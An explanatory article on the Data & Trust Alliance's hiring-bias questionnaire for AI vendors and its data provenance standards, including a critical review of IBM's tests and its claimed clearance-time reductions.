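# The Data & Trust Alliance and IBM: standards for algorithmic bias and data provenance

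## The founding of the Alliance and its safeguards for hiring software, 2020–2022

The Data & Trust Alliance is a non-profit consortium of large companies that writes voluntary tools to help companies judge AI products and datasets from outside suppliers. Its co-chairs are Ken Chenault, a former chief executive of American Express, and Sam Palmisano, a former chief executive of IBM. Its two best-known products are a questionnaire about bias in hiring software, released in December 2021, and a set of standards for recording where datasets come from, proposed in November 2023. IBM belongs to the Alliance, helped write both, tested the standards and sells related services. Much of the public information about these tools therefore comes from parties with a stake in them.

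Both products respond to the same problem. A company that buys AI software usually cannot see what training data the vendor chose, what the vendor decided the model should predict or what tests it ran. Similarly, a company that buys a dataset may receive a million records with no account of their provenance, meaning where they came from, how they were made and what rights attach to them. Good metadata (information about a dataset, such as its owner, date and licence) would help, but only the seller can supply most of it.

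Hiring software can show algorithmic bias, which means that an automated system gives some groups of people systematically worse results without good reason. This can happen without anyone intending it. Olson (2024), in *The AI Challenge*, describes a company that has mostly hired men as systems engineers and trains a model on their résumés. The model may then mark down an applicant who went to a women's college. Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm in 2018 because it penalised women, according to *Standards for Hiring Algorithms*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Chenault explained in NPR's *Can companies police the biases found in artificial intelligence?* (2021) that removing the obvious criteria is not enough, because some variables create bias only in combination with others.

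Before the Alliance existed, outsiders had little information about hiring software. In *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2019) tried to learn how vendors of tests for job applicants built their products and checked them for bias, using what the vendors had chosen to disclose.

### How the Alliance began

The Alliance dates its establishment to September 2020 in its press release *Leading Employers Adopt Criteria To Mitigate Algorithmic Bias In Workforce Decisions* (2021). Chenault and Palmisano assembled it mainly by calling on the chief executives of big companies, as Lohr (2021) reported in *Group Backed by Top Companies Moves to Combat A.I. Bias in Hiring* in The New York Times. Jon Iwata became founding executive director. According to CWS 3.0, a staffing-industry newsletter, he worked with senior executives chosen by the members' chief executives,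 and the Alliance operated within the Center for Global Enterprise, a New York non-profit. The Alliance has deliberately kept its membership small, and Olson counted 26 businesses and organisations.

Members chose to start with software used in decisions about hiring, promotion, training and pay. They had learned from internal surveys that their human-resources departments were adopting AI quickly and that most of it came from suppliers. Lohr reported that the departments knew little about how the suppliers' models worked or what data they used. Saira Jesani, then the Alliance's deputy executive director, told Olson that in 2021 bias overtook privacy as the members' biggest concern.

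From the start, the founders said they wanted to change purchasing practice and would leave policy and theory to others. Iwata said in the release, "Our only measure of success is adoption by practitioners in business."

The Alliance's documents are not binding in themselves. Its questionnaire is a consortium tool, a text that a group of companies agreed on and that each may use, alter or ignore. A law, by contrast, binds everyone it covers, and a court or regulator can punish a breach. A formal standard is usually voluntary, but it comes from a standards body with published procedures for drafting, comment and approval, and a buyer can write it into a contract as a fixed reference.

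### What the Safeguards contain

On 8 December 2021 the Alliance announced the Algorithmic Bias Safeguards for Workforce (the Safeguards). Their core is a questionnaire that vendors complete, with 55 questions in 13 categories. The Alliance also provided educational material for staff new to algorithmic bias, a scorecard for grading and comparing vendors, and guidance on fitting the Safeguards into a company's existing purchasing process.

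The Alliance named five of the subjects in the release: training data and model design, bias testing methods, bias remediation, transparency and accountability, and the vendor's commitments on AI ethics and diversity. *Standards for Hiring Algorithms* groups the questions under broader themes and adds one subject, the business case for using an algorithm at all.

Lohr described in some detail a question about "proxy" data, which looks neutral but stands in for race, sex or age. Its examples are an applicant's type of cellphone, sports affiliations and social club memberships. A vendor can delete the field for sex from its training data and truthfully say that the model never receives it. But if the data still show that an applicant played softball and belongs to a women's professional club, the model can recover most of the deleted information.

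A working group of experts from member companies wrote the criteria. The experts came from human resources, AI, information technology, procurement, law, and diversity and inclusion. Jesani told Olson that more than 80 people took part, some from outside the membership. She mentioned a distinguished engineer at IBM, the head of diversity at the National Football League and an assistant general counsel at Nike. IBM wrote in its 2021 environmental, social and governance (ESG) report that it "helped lead the development" of the criteria, but the Alliance credited the working group as a whole.

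More than 200 specialists from business, academia and civil society then commented on the draft. Leading vendors of HR and AI products also commented, so some of the companies the questions were meant to assess helped to refine them. There is a practical case for including vendors, since they know which questions they can answer and which will only produce boilerplate. But it also gave them a chance to soften the questions, and the public accounts do not show what changed at that stage.

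In outline, the buyer's purchasing team chooses the full questionnaire or a shorter version for beginners, both free to any organisation, member or not, and sends it to each vendor on its shortlist. Each vendor's staff write answers, which are shared only with the buyer and not with the rest of the Alliance. The buyer's human-resources and legal staff then read the answers against a guide that explains what each question means, why it matters and "what a good answer looks like—red, yellow, green", as Jesani told Olson. They convert the colours into scores, enter them on the scorecard and compare the vendors. The Alliance calls the scorecard qualitative, and the buyer weighs the result alongside its other considerations.

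### A worked example

Suppose an employer uses a screening tool on 200 applicants, 100 from each of two groups. The tool passes 60 from the first group and 40 from the second. The selection rates are 60% and 40%, and dividing the lower by the higher gives 0.40 / 0.60, or about 0.67.

American employers commonly compare that number with 0.80, the threshold in the four-fifths rule, which comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures that federal agencies adopted in 1978. A selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate suggests adverse impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages one group, whether or not anyone intended it to. To meet that threshold here, the tool would have had to pass at least 48 people from the second group.

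A ratio of 0.67 is a warning but does not by itself show that a hiring tool is unlawful. Davis Wright Tremaine's *EEOC Reminds Employers That Automated Decision-Making Systems Might Discriminate* (2023) explains that the employer can still defend the tool by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The question then becomes whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. (The EEOC is the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the federal law on job discrimination.) Raghavan and Kim (2026) argue in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that the "rule" is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination, and that it is a crude test that often flags the wrong practices and misses others.

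If the example had only ten applicants per group, with six and four passing, the ratio would still be 0.67, but the gap would be two people and could easily be chance. With 100 per group, a gap between 60% and 40% would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times. If each group had 10,000 applicants, and 60% of one and 50% of the other passed, the ratio would be 0.83, above the four-fifths threshold. Yet chance could not plausibly explain the difference, and a thousand fewer people from the second group would pass.

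With the Safeguards, the purchasing team at the employer with the 0.67 could also ask the vendor whether the model uses proxies such as club memberships and whose careers the training data describe. Under bias testing, it could ask which groups the vendor compared, on whose applicants and by what measure. Under remediation, it could ask what the vendor changes after finding a gap. (The proxy question is in Lohr's report; the others illustrate subjects that the Alliance listed.) With good answers, the employer would learn a lot about where the gap might come from.

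They would not reveal the gap. The vendor might honestly report a ratio of 0.92 among another customer's applicants. The 0.67 appears only when this employer counts its own. According to JD Supra's summary of 2023 EEOC guidance, the legal issue is the tool's effect on the employer's own applicants and employees, whatever evidence the vendor has from elsewhere. The Safeguards grade a vendor's account of its methods, so someone still has to measure the results after the purchase.

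Olson recounts a case that shows the difference. An older applicant to iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, exposed bias in its hiring software by testing what the software did. After being rejected, the applicant sent the same résumé again with a younger birthdate and got an interview. The EEOC sued over software that screened out older people, and the company settled for $365,000 without admitting wrongdoing.

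### Who adopted the Safeguards, and what that meant

The Alliance named 13 adopters in the release: the technology companies IBM, Meta and Diveplane; Mastercard and American Express in payments; Humana and CVS Health in health care; the sportswear makers Nike and Under Armour; and Walmart, General Motors, Deloitte and Nielsen. Together they employed more than three and a half million people. Other sources give different totals, but only 13 is supported by a full list. Black Enterprise's *Data & Trust Alliance Group Fighting Artificial Intelligence Bias In The Work Force* gives 14, but lists Nike twice. *Standards for Hiring Algorithms* gives 22, but names only three. That figure may include members that were still evaluating the Safeguards, since the Alliance mentioned such companies without counting them.

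It is less clear what these companies had agreed to do. Chenault told NPR that every company involved had "agreed to follow every step" and that the Alliance would measure whether they did. *Standards for Hiring Algorithms* reports that members did not have to use the materials. Both can be true if membership did not require using them but the 13 companies volunteered to commit to it. But the Alliance's release used looser wording than Chenault did. It said members "can now supplement" their vendor evaluations with the Safeguards, and companies can adapt the questions. A company that used 20 of the 55 questions for one purchase could probably have honestly called itself an adopter. TriplePundit, a business news site, wrote the next day that the companies had so far been vague about how they would manage bias.

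The measurement that Chenault promised has not surfaced. In January 2022 Robyn Bennett, the Alliance's chief operating officer, declined to elaborate on the initiative for SHRM's *HR Gets Help Vetting AI Tools* (2022), preferring to wait until members had more experience with it, which was reasonable six weeks after the launch. Nearly five years after the launch, neither the Alliance nor any adopter appears to have published how many vendors answered the questions, how they scored, or whether any employer turned down a product because of the vendor's answers. The consortium, by then the Data & Trusted AI Alliance, still listed the Safeguards in October 2025 when it released a broader framework for assessing AI vendors, but the listing is little evidence that employers use them.

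### The critics

Cathy O'Neil welcomed the Alliance's existence but thought its first product inadequate. In *Hiring Algorithms Can't Be Fixed by Employers Alone*, a column for Bloomberg, she objected that the Safeguards set no specific, binding standards. Without a threshold that defines discrimination, she argued, they "won't really guard against anything". She also didn't want the Alliance to adopt the usual threshold, the four-fifths rule. If 5% of white candidates get through a filter, the rule is satisfied when 4% of Black candidates do, and a vendor that optimises its model to just meet the rule can keep that gap indefinitely. O'Neil wanted workers' advocates to help write binding rules, on the model of the Worker Rights Consortium, which students founded in 2000 to set standards for clothing factories and other suppliers abroad.

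Ashley Casovan, then executive director of the Responsible AI Institute, made a related complaint to Lohr. She called the big companies' commitments encouraging, but said that "having the companies do it on their own is problematic" and that an independent authority should do the work. Both critics had a stake in the question, since O'Neil runs an algorithm-auditing business, as she acknowledged in the column, and Casovan's institute was developing a certification system for AI products. Those interests don't determine whether their arguments are right, but the two were no more neutral about outside audits than the Alliance was about its questionnaire.

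The red, yellow and green guide comes closest to answering O'Neil's objection about thresholds, although Jesani described it in a magazine interview and was not replying to her. The guide gives buyers a shared idea of what a bad answer is. But it sets a threshold for the vendor's explanation, while O'Neil was asking for a threshold on who gets through the filter, so her objection holds on that point.

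Another problem is that the person answering the questionnaire wants to make the sale. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at the University of North Carolina, told Olson that without regulation, vendors can make many kinds of claims that could deceive an employer. A buyer who could catch a misleading answer about model design would have less need of the questionnaire. Because the answers stay between vendor and customer, outsiders can't compare what a vendor told Nike with what it told Walmart.

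A vendor's claim that "our models comply with the four-fifths rule" can mislead, even though many HR departments would accept it. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a World Privacy Forum study of tools for governing AI, cites a 2019 survey of 18 vendors of hiring assessments. Three vendors explicitly invoked the rule, and several claimed to test their models for bias and fix any they found. The study also found software that encoded the rule's 80% threshold and applied it well outside American employment law. It did not examine the Safeguards, but its general warning applies to them: a governance tool that nobody has evaluated can create a false sense of confidence.

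The chief executives of HiredScore and Pymetrics, which both sell hiring software, endorsed the Safeguards in the Alliance's release. HiredScore later cited its inclusion in the initiative as one of its credentials in responsible AI, but helping to draft a questionnaire does not show how a company's product treats applicants.

The questions still have some value. By the members' own account, their HR departments had been buying software with little idea of what was in it. A department that sends vendors the 55 questions and reads the replies with a decent guide will know more than it did, and may also learn which vendors cannot answer.

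### The law on hiring software

In December 2021, the same month that the Alliance adopted its questionnaire, New York City passed a law on automated tools for employment decisions. Employers that use them in the city must commission independent bias audits and notify candidates at least ten business days ahead, with fines of up to $1,500 per violation, as CWS 3.0 reported. The law was due to take effect in January 2023, and IBM was soon advising employers on how to prepare for the yearly audit, in *Global executives and AI strategy for HR*. Federal regulation has moved the other way. The EEOC has proposed to rescind the 1978 guidelines from which the four-fifths rule comes. Its agenda projected final action in November 2026 and effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review, and the proposal has gone to the White House for review, as Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw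 Disparate Impact Guidance*. The federal government's personnel office had already dropped the guidelines from its own hiring regulations on 31 July, after a Justice Department opinion against them in June, as NT Lakis noted in *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026). Employers remain liable for adverse impact because Congress wrote that liability into the Civil Rights Act of 1991 and an agency cannot repeal a statute, as Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) explains. State rules vary. California and New Jersey are among the states that have enacted or proposed rules on AI in employment, while Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026. Daily Report adds that employers cannot pass the risk to a supplier, even a reputable one, since applicants who sue generally go after the company that used the tool.

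## The data provenance standards: from eight proposals to version 1.0.0, 2023–2024

An employer could use the Safeguards to ask a vendor what data its hiring model was trained on. By 2023 many of the Alliance's members were building their own AI tools, and they had similar questions about the datasets they bought and, often, those they already owned.

ChatGPT, released a year earlier, had made the question more urgent. Companies were adapting large language models, the models behind chatbots, to their own work. One method, fine-tuning, trains an existing model further on specialised data and can require a huge amount of internal information, according to Tech Brew's *Big companies are banding together to better label AI data* (2023). This information often includes data from outside the company, which can come from customers, suppliers, and weather and location services, according to Lohr's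 *Big Companies Find a Way to Identify A.I. Data They Can Trust*.

The Alliance's first idea was a standard for data quality. Kristina Podnar, its senior policy director, told CMS Critic, a trade site, that "quality is very subjective", but that companies can agree on where data originated. Quality does depend on how the data are used. House prices from 2015 are poor data for valuing a home today but excellent data for studying the 2015 market. A provenance record gives the facts about a dataset so that readers can decide whether the data are good enough for their purpose.

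To show demand for the standards, the Alliance cited two surveys in its press release, *Leading Corporations Introduce Data Provenance Standards* (2023). In IBM's own survey, 61% of chief executives named unclear lineage and provenance as a top barrier to adopting generative AI. (Lineage is the record of how a dataset has moved and changed since someone made it.) In a survey by the software company Anaconda, data scientists reported spending almost 40% of their time preparing and cleaning data, but the survey doesn't show how much of that time better labels would save. While the standards were still a draft, Thi Montalvo, a data scientist at the health start-up Transcarent, told Lohr her guess was that better labels would save 15% to 20% of the time spent on data projects. Transcarent is a member of the Alliance.

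Experts from 19 member organisations wrote the standards, and the release names 16 of those organisations. Most are large companies, such as Pfizer, UPS and Walmart, but they also include AARP, the American association for older people, and a few start-ups. Rob Thomas, IBM's senior vice president for software and chief commercial officer, chaired the initiative.

According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the group collected 25 cases in which missing provenance had caused trouble and cut 53 candidate standards to eight, judging them by business value and feasibility. Sellers took part, as they had with the Safeguards. Dun & Bradstreet, which sells business data, helped test the draft.

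### The eight proposals

The Alliance published the draft on 30 November 2023. The definitions below follow Nicastro (2023), in *AI Transparency*, and some examples come from Slaughter and May's *US Data & Trust Alliance announce first cross-industry standards for data provenance*.

| Proposed standard | What the supplier records |
|---|---|
| Source | The person, organisation, system or device that the data came from |
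| Legal rights | The laws that apply, any copyright or trademark, the credits owed, and limits on where processing may happen |
| Privacy and protection | The kinds of sensitive data in the set, and any techniques for protecting them |
| Generation date | A timestamp for the creation of the dataset |
| Data type | What kind of data the set contains and how it is organised |
| Generation method | How the data came about, for example through web crawling, data mining or sensors |
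| Intended use and restrictions | What the data are for, and who further down the line should not get them |
| Lineage | Pointers to the records of the datasets that make up this one |

Each record also carries a unique ID, which is needed to trace the data's lineage. If a broker merges three datasets, the record for the merged set can list the IDs of the originals, and a buyer can look each one up and ask about any gaps. Michael Meehan, general counsel of the software start-up Howso, told IAPP that brokers who combine data "from all over the place" should pass on labels reaching all the way upstream.

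A record describes a whole dataset rather than its individual tables or rows. This keeps the work manageable, but a dataset with mixed contents gets a single label.

The Alliance found that only one of the eight items, the generation date, appeared consistently in metadata at the time. Five others had accepted terms, but suppliers did not use them reliably. For example, "PII" (personally identifiable information) is widely understood in the business, but a dataset full of it may arrive without the tag, so each new user has to review it again. The Alliance called the other two items entirely new: the unique ID, and the standard for intended use and restrictions. Lineage could not work without the ID. The release cites no survey or sample for these findings, so they are best read as the working group's experience.

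"Entirely new" was also too strong, because Timnit Gebru and colleagues had proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) that dataset makers state which tasks their dataset suits and which it does not. Their datasheet is a set of questions that people answer in prose, whereas the Alliance wanted short entries in fixed fields, which software can sort and compare.

### Version 1.0.0

The Alliance had aimed to release the first version in the second quarter of 2024, but it probably came out in July. Cybersecurity Dive reports a July release, and Saira Jesani, by then the Alliance's executive director, was already describing the simplified standards on 22 July in Help Net Security's *Cross-industry standards for data provenance in AI* (2024). In *How IBM is gaining operational efficiency through enhanced data provenance transparency* (Montgomery, 2024), IBM's chief privacy officer wrote on 4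 November that the formal announcement had come three months earlier. IBM's case study of its own tests is dated June 2024, which is easy to mistake for the release date.

Jesani reported that the draft had gone through more than 150 working sessions and tests with more than 50 organisations. The eight standards had become three: source, provenance and use. These kept most of the original content. Garrepy reported in *Data & Trust Alliance Releases v1.0.0 of Data Provenance Standards* that the Alliance had also revised the metadata to favour detail that "shows, not tells", so that a reviewer gets evidence as well as assurances.

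David Kemp posted a tree with the names of the main fields to *Naming for DP Model and Specification* (2025), an OASIS discussion thread. OASIS is an international body through which companies turn technical proposals into formal open standards. Its committee later used version 1.0.0 as the starting point for a separate draft.

**Source** identifies the dataset and its supplier. The main field is the issuer, with an address. Montgomery explains that third parties can republish data as if it were their own, so a buyer needs to know whether the provider is the real owner and whom to contact. Kemp's tree omits simpler entries, such as the title, the unique ID and the location of the metadata. But Lisa Bobbit, a Cisco engineer who co-chairs the OASIS committee, lists them among the baseline information in *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI*.

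**Provenance** covers how the data came to exist, with fields for its origin, the geography of that origin, the method, the format and the period over which the data arose. The term "source" may confuse readers of the 2023 draft, where it meant the origin of the data. Version 1.0.0 lists a broker as the issuer under source, and the company that first collected the data as the origin under provenance. The method field matters because, as Montgomery notes, firms that aggregate data often don't disclose how they got it.

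**Use** is the longest part. It starts with a confidentiality classification, which names the types of sensitive data in the set and the regulation that applies to them. The consents field covers the wording people saw when they gave up their data. The supplier also gives the category, settings and result of any privacy tools used. IBM had recommended something similar, arguing that nobody can say accurately whether data are "anonymised" without understanding various legal definitions and rules. Other fields cover the licence, any copyright, patent or trademark, and where a buyer may or may not store and process the data. The last main field is the intended purpose.

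A supplier can fill all this in by hand or with the Alliance's free generator, a web form that produces the record as a JSON, YAML, CSV or XML file (Podnar, 2025, *DPS Metadata Generator uploaded*). Most companies' software can already read these formats.

### An example: call transcripts from a broker

Suppose a bank in Ohio buys 400,000 transcripts of customer-service calls from a broker. The table follows the fields of version 1.0.0 in a simplified format, with invented names and entries.

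| Part | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Title and ID | Furniture support calls 2022, LD-0417 |
| Source | Issuer | Larkfield Data, a broker, with its address |
| Provenance | Origin | The telephone helpline of a furniture retailer |
| Provenance | Origin geography | United States |
| Provenance | Method | Recorded calls, transcribed by software |
| Provenance | Generation period | January to December 2022 |
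| Provenance | Format | Text in JSON files |
| Use | Confidentiality class | Personal information; California Consumer Privacy Act |
| Use | Privacy tools | Automatic removal of names, phone numbers and card numbers |
| Use | Consents | Recorded notice: "We may record this call and share it to improve customer-service software" |
| Use | Licence | Internal use by the buyer; no resale |
| Use | Storage and processing | United States only |
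| Use | Intended purpose | Building customer-service tools |

Two teams at the bank ask to use the transcripts. The first wants to fine-tune a model that summarises the bank's own support calls for its staff, on servers in Virginia. The reviewer checks the request against the record. The purpose and the notice that callers heard both match, the licence allows internal use, and the servers are in the right country. The reviewer approves the request, perhaps after checking a sample of transcripts for names that the software missed. The team would have to ask the broker for different terms if it later wanted to move the work to servers in Ireland.

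The second team wants to train a model that predicts which borrowers will miss payments. Callers who complained about a late sofa agreed to help improve customer-service software, and the broker is offering the data for the same purpose. Neither the callers' consent nor the broker's offer covers credit decisions, so the reviewer refuses without opening a transcript. The reviewer is applying the bank's own rules to the facts in the record. The record doesn't ban credit scoring by name, and nothing in it would stop the team from going ahead anyway.

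### What a record cannot show

If the retailer added the recorded notice late, so that 12,000 of the 400,000 callers never heard it, the entry under consents would look the same. The broker may not know about the gap, because it copied the wording from the retailer. It also couldn't mark which 3% of the transcripts are affected, because one record covers the whole set.

The main weakness of the standards is that a record contains a supplier's claims, and filling it in does not verify them. IBM acknowledged in its 2024 case study, *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards*, that public provenance information can be wrong or missing and that staff then have to follow up by hand. The AI Alliance, a different group with a similar name, treats checking as a separate job. Its Open Trusted Data Initiative wants datasets to come with a stated licence and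 provenance, and plans software to test whether the data match those statements.

The Alliance's members have compared their labels to food-safety standards, which require basic facts about where food came from and who handled it. Food inspectors can visit factories, and companies that lie on their packets can be prosecuted, but the Alliance's standards are voluntary and it has no inspectors. A written record still helps the buyer, particularly if it is part of the purchase contract, because it gives the buyer a specific claim to hold the seller to if the information turns out to be false.

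Meehan gave IAPP the example of Everalbum, a photo-app company that the US Federal Trade Commission ordered to delete algorithms trained on users' pictures, partly because it could not show in which states it had valid consent. Meehan argued that a company with labelled data could show in which states users had agreed and avoid having to delete everything. That seems plausible if the company kept each state's photos as a separate dataset with its own record, but a single label for all the photos would not help. Even with perfect records, the company might have to retrain the model without the photos that lacked consent.

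The Alliance acknowledged another limit in its 2023 release, calling the standards "less applicable to large language models trained with public, web-scale datasets". Slaughter and May, a law firm, found a similar warning in the material that accompanied the draft. The fields are hard to fill in for a crawl of the public web, which has millions of origins with different owners and terms, and most of the people who wrote the pages never saw a consent notice. A single record for the whole crawl would need entries something like "various" under origin and "mixed" under copyright, which would give a reviewer almost no information. A separate record for every site would be more useful, but few site owners would write one.

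The standards fit best where a company can choose its data and question the supplier. Lohr reported that they are mainly for business data that companies use in their own AI programs or feed selectively into systems from firms such as OpenAI and Google. A bank that fine-tunes a commercial chatbot on call transcripts can have no record for the text the chatbot was originally trained on, even if it has a full record for the transcripts.

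### PROV and the EU's training-data summary

The W3C, which sets standards for the web, published a general model of provenance called PROV in 2013. The Alliance believed its own standards were the first for data provenance to apply across industries, which is therefore true only of this kind of business label. PROV describes history as a chain of entities, activities and agents. In the transcript example, the recordings are an entity, transcription is an activity that used them and generated the transcripts, and the agent is whoever ran the software. Removing the names would be another activity, with its own agent and time. PROV can therefore show each step separately, whereas the Alliance's record has one field for method. PROV can also record who wrote the provenance information and when, though this doesn't make the information true. However, its core has no fields for licences, consents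 or storage locations, which a purchasing department cares about most, so users have to add them. For example, Croissant 1.1, a format for describing machine-learning datasets that MLCommons (2026) released in February, combines PROV with separate vocabularies for permitted uses, according to the ODI, a British open-data institute.

When the Alliance published its draft, Slaughter and May wrote that it remained to be seen whether the law would force the makers of large language models to disclose their data. Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act now requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, on a template from the European Commission. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older ones have until August 2027. The summary describes a model's training data as a whole, and anyone can read it, while an Alliance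 record describes one dataset and normally goes only to the buyer. The summary also covers the web data that the Alliance's standards handle badly. Most providers must list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. But the summary is much less detailed than an Alliance record. A publisher may learn that a company scraped its site, but not which articles the company took, and the bank's reviewer could not use the summary to decide what to do with the call transcripts.

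## IBM's tests of the provenance standards, 2024

When a team at IBM wants to use a dataset, it asks for data clearance, an internal review in which staff decide whether the company may use the data and for what. In 2024 IBM tested the Alliance's standards in this process and later reported that the average request took less than half as long as before. No other company appears to have published a test of the standards in as much detail.

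### Data clearance at IBM

IBM explained in *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (2024) that clearance reviewers document a dataset's lineage, apply controls to the dataset and set guidelines for its use and re-use. Clearance requests pass through the Integrated Governance Program, which IBM built by expanding its privacy programme to cover data and AI (IBM, 2024).

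Montgomery reported that by August 2024 IBM had received more clearance requests than in all of 2023, both for third-party data and for its own. That implies a monthly rate at least one and a half times the previous year's.

Reviewers had to chase missing details, and sometimes had to check even complete records by hand because suppliers used terms inconsistently. One supplier might call data "anonymised" after deleting the names, while another might use the word only if ages and postcodes had also been made less precise. Lee Cox, IBM's vice president for integrated governance, said it "would be a game changer" if organisations could agree on one framework.

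### How IBM ran the test

IBM tested whether the standards improved the quality of its data and cut the time staff spent submitting and reviewing clearance requests.

It began on paper, comparing the draft with its own intake rules for datasets that go into foundation models (large general models that developers adapt to many tasks). IBM wanted to know whether the draft's metadata would let a reviewer judge a dataset's suitability for four uses:

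- pre-training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data
- fine-tuning, together with alignment, which shapes how the model behaves
- evaluation, which tests what the model can do
- synthetic data generation, in which software produces artificial data

A dataset can suit one of these uses and not another. A set of exam questions, for example, may be useful for evaluating a model only until the model has trained on the answers.

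IBM then asked dataset developers and researchers, some experienced and some not, to apply the standards to common types of dataset. Some datasets contained only IBM data. Others included third-party proprietary data, such as material under a commercial licence. A third type contained hate speech, abusive language, profanity or other explicit material, which a company might need to train a filter.

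Finally, experts from IBM's AI ethics teams checked the records for completeness and accuracy, and reviewed them with the people who had filled them in. Those people's difficulties generally came from how the draft and its guidance were presented, not from a lack of expertise. This was useful to learn before the release, because the staff of a small data broker would probably misread any definition that IBM's own researchers misread, and would have no ethics team to ask.

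IBM did not publish how many people or datasets were in the test, or how often the records contained mistakes. Its own employees filled in the records, even for third-party data. The test therefore gives some evidence of whether people can understand the fields, but very little of whether outside suppliers would complete them, or do so honestly.

IBM also shared some of its own taxonomies and intake requirements with the Alliance to help with the revision. As a result, the standards may suit IBM's process better than other companies' processes.

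### The two recommendations

IBM published two of its recommendations. The first, on privacy, was that the record should name the tool a supplier had used to protect the data, instead of indicating whether the data were anonymised, which depends on legal definitions. The buyer's reviewer can then find out what the tool does and apply the relevant law.

Version 1.0.0 largely follows this advice. According to Garrepy, the Alliance made its questions about privacy-enhancing technologies more specific. The fields cover the category, settings and result of any tool. A supplier now mostly describes what it did to the data and leaves the legal conclusion to the buyer.

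The second recommendation was to make intended use a mandatory field, so that reviewers could more easily judge whether a dataset suited a purpose and whether that purpose complied with the licence. In the example of the call transcripts, the reviewer turned down the credit-scoring team partly because the broker had stated a different purpose. If that field had been blank, the reviewer would have had to rely on the callers' consent alone or write to the broker.

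It is less certain that the Alliance accepted this one. Version 1.0.0 has a field for intended purpose, and CDP Institute's *Why data provenance standards are essential for modern marketing success* (2024) lists a dataset's best "fit for purpose" among the things suppliers are required to identify. But the post uses similar language about nearly every field it describes, so it is weak evidence that a record with no stated purpose would fail.

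### The 58% and 62% reductions

In June 2024 IBM reported that clearance reviews had become faster, but gave no figures. In November, Montgomery wrote that the average processing time for a clearance request had fallen over eight months by 58% for third-party data and 62% for IBM's own. Montgomery particularly credited the fields for method, confidentiality classification and data issuer.

These reductions are large, and they came while requests were surging, which would normally make a queue longer. Something at IBM clearly improved, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the standards.

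IBM acknowledged in June that "concurrent technology and process enhancements" had also influenced the results, although it considered the standards "a meaningful contributing factor". Montgomery repeated in November that the eight months included other changes. *Accelerating innovation through centralized AI governance*, a later IBM case study, describes two that may have been among them. IBM had unified the way it took in data across procurement, research and development, and had connected several of its own software products, including watsonx.governance and IBM Knowledge Catalog. Either change could speed up clearance without any new metadata. In the case study, IBM also calls the two percentages "estimated" and says only that the standards "helped contribute" to them.

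None of these accounts includes the original processing time in hours or days, the number of requests behind the averages, or a comparison group that kept the old process. IBM also did not explain whether "processing time" meant the hours staff worked or the days a team waited. The difference matters because hiring more reviewers would shorten the wait without making each review faster.

The eight months began in early 2024, and version 1.0.0 probably came out in July, so IBM worked with drafts for most of the period. It put "key elements" of the standards into its programme and aligned its internal rules with them "where appropriate". The percentages therefore describe IBM's partial adaptation of the standards, and a company that adopted all of version 1.0.0 might get a different result.

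It is also odd that the larger fall was for IBM's own data. Two of the three fields that Montgomery singled out, method and issuer, mostly concern outsiders, who may not disclose how they got their data or whether they own it. IBM should rarely have either problem with datasets it made itself. Clearer shared terms could still have helped its own teams, and a gap of four percentage points may mean nothing. But if much of the gain came from better software or a simpler intake process, which would speed up every request, one would expect a similar fall for both kinds of data.

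### How a 58% fall can come about

In an invented example, a company's average clearance request took 50 hours in January and 21 hours in August, a fall of 58%.

| Stage | January | August | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chasing missing details | 20 hours | 9 hours | New provenance fields |
| Waiting for a reviewer | 15 hours | 3 hours | A single intake system |
| Reading and deciding | 10 hours | 9 hours | Practice |
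| Copying details between systems | 5 hours | 0 hours | Connected software |
| **Total** | **50 hours** | **21 hours** | |

The provenance fields saved 11 of the 29 hours. On their own they would have cut the average by 22%, which is still a good result for a form. The 58% cut that the company announced covers all the changes, so it would have been the same if the fields had saved only 2 hours and the other changes 27.

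The average can also fall without any request getting faster, if a larger share of requests are easy. Suppose a hard request always takes 60 hours and an easy one always takes 10. If 80 of every 100 requests are hard in January, the average is 50 hours. If only 22 are hard in August, the average is 21 hours. A shift that large is unlikely, but a smaller one, from 80 hard requests to 60, would cut the average by 20%, to 40 hours.

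IBM's mix of requests could have changed in this way, because both its workload and its catalogue of cleared data were growing. IBM reports approving more than 1,000 datasets and models for potential re-use, although the headline figure on the same page is more than 2,000. If a team asks to re-use a dataset that reviewers have already examined, the second review should be short. IBM has not disclosed whether it counts such requests in the average.

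IBM could have separated these causes with a fairly simple experiment. It could have alternated requests between the new fields and the old form, in the same months and with the same software and reviewers. The difference between the two groups would have been a reasonable estimate of the new fields' effect. But the experiment would have slowed half of the requests at a busy time, which a company with a backlog may not want.

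IBM never gave a figure for the other measure, data quality. In June it wrote only that its "initial observations" pointed to a possible improvement, and in November Montgomery said the quality of the catalogue of cleared data was improving but did not explain how IBM judged that. IBM also gave no figure for the quality of its clearance decisions. Reviews could have become faster because reviewers were less careful. To rule that out, IBM would need to report how often it cleared a dataset and later had to restrict or withdraw it, before and after the change.

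### IBM's several roles

IBM had reasons to want a good result. Rob Thomas, its head of software, chaired the initiative, and IBM staff helped write the standards. IBM's Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology developed the governance programme that handles clearance requests, supplied the experts who checked the test records, and published the June case study. Nobody outside IBM appears to have audited the figures.

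IBM also sells the technology it used in the tests. Montgomery ends the post by suggesting that if IBM can make something work for itself, it can help its clients do the same, and the page offers IBM's AI governance services. Brown explained in *Four strategic shifts to supercharge value creation with your AI governance program* that IBM's internal programme runs on its own technology, which makes it "a living lab for our products". Faster clearance is therefore good publicity for both the standards and the software. IBM now displays the 58% and 62% figures prominently in its case study of the whole governance programme, so readers can come across them as evidence for either the standards or the software.

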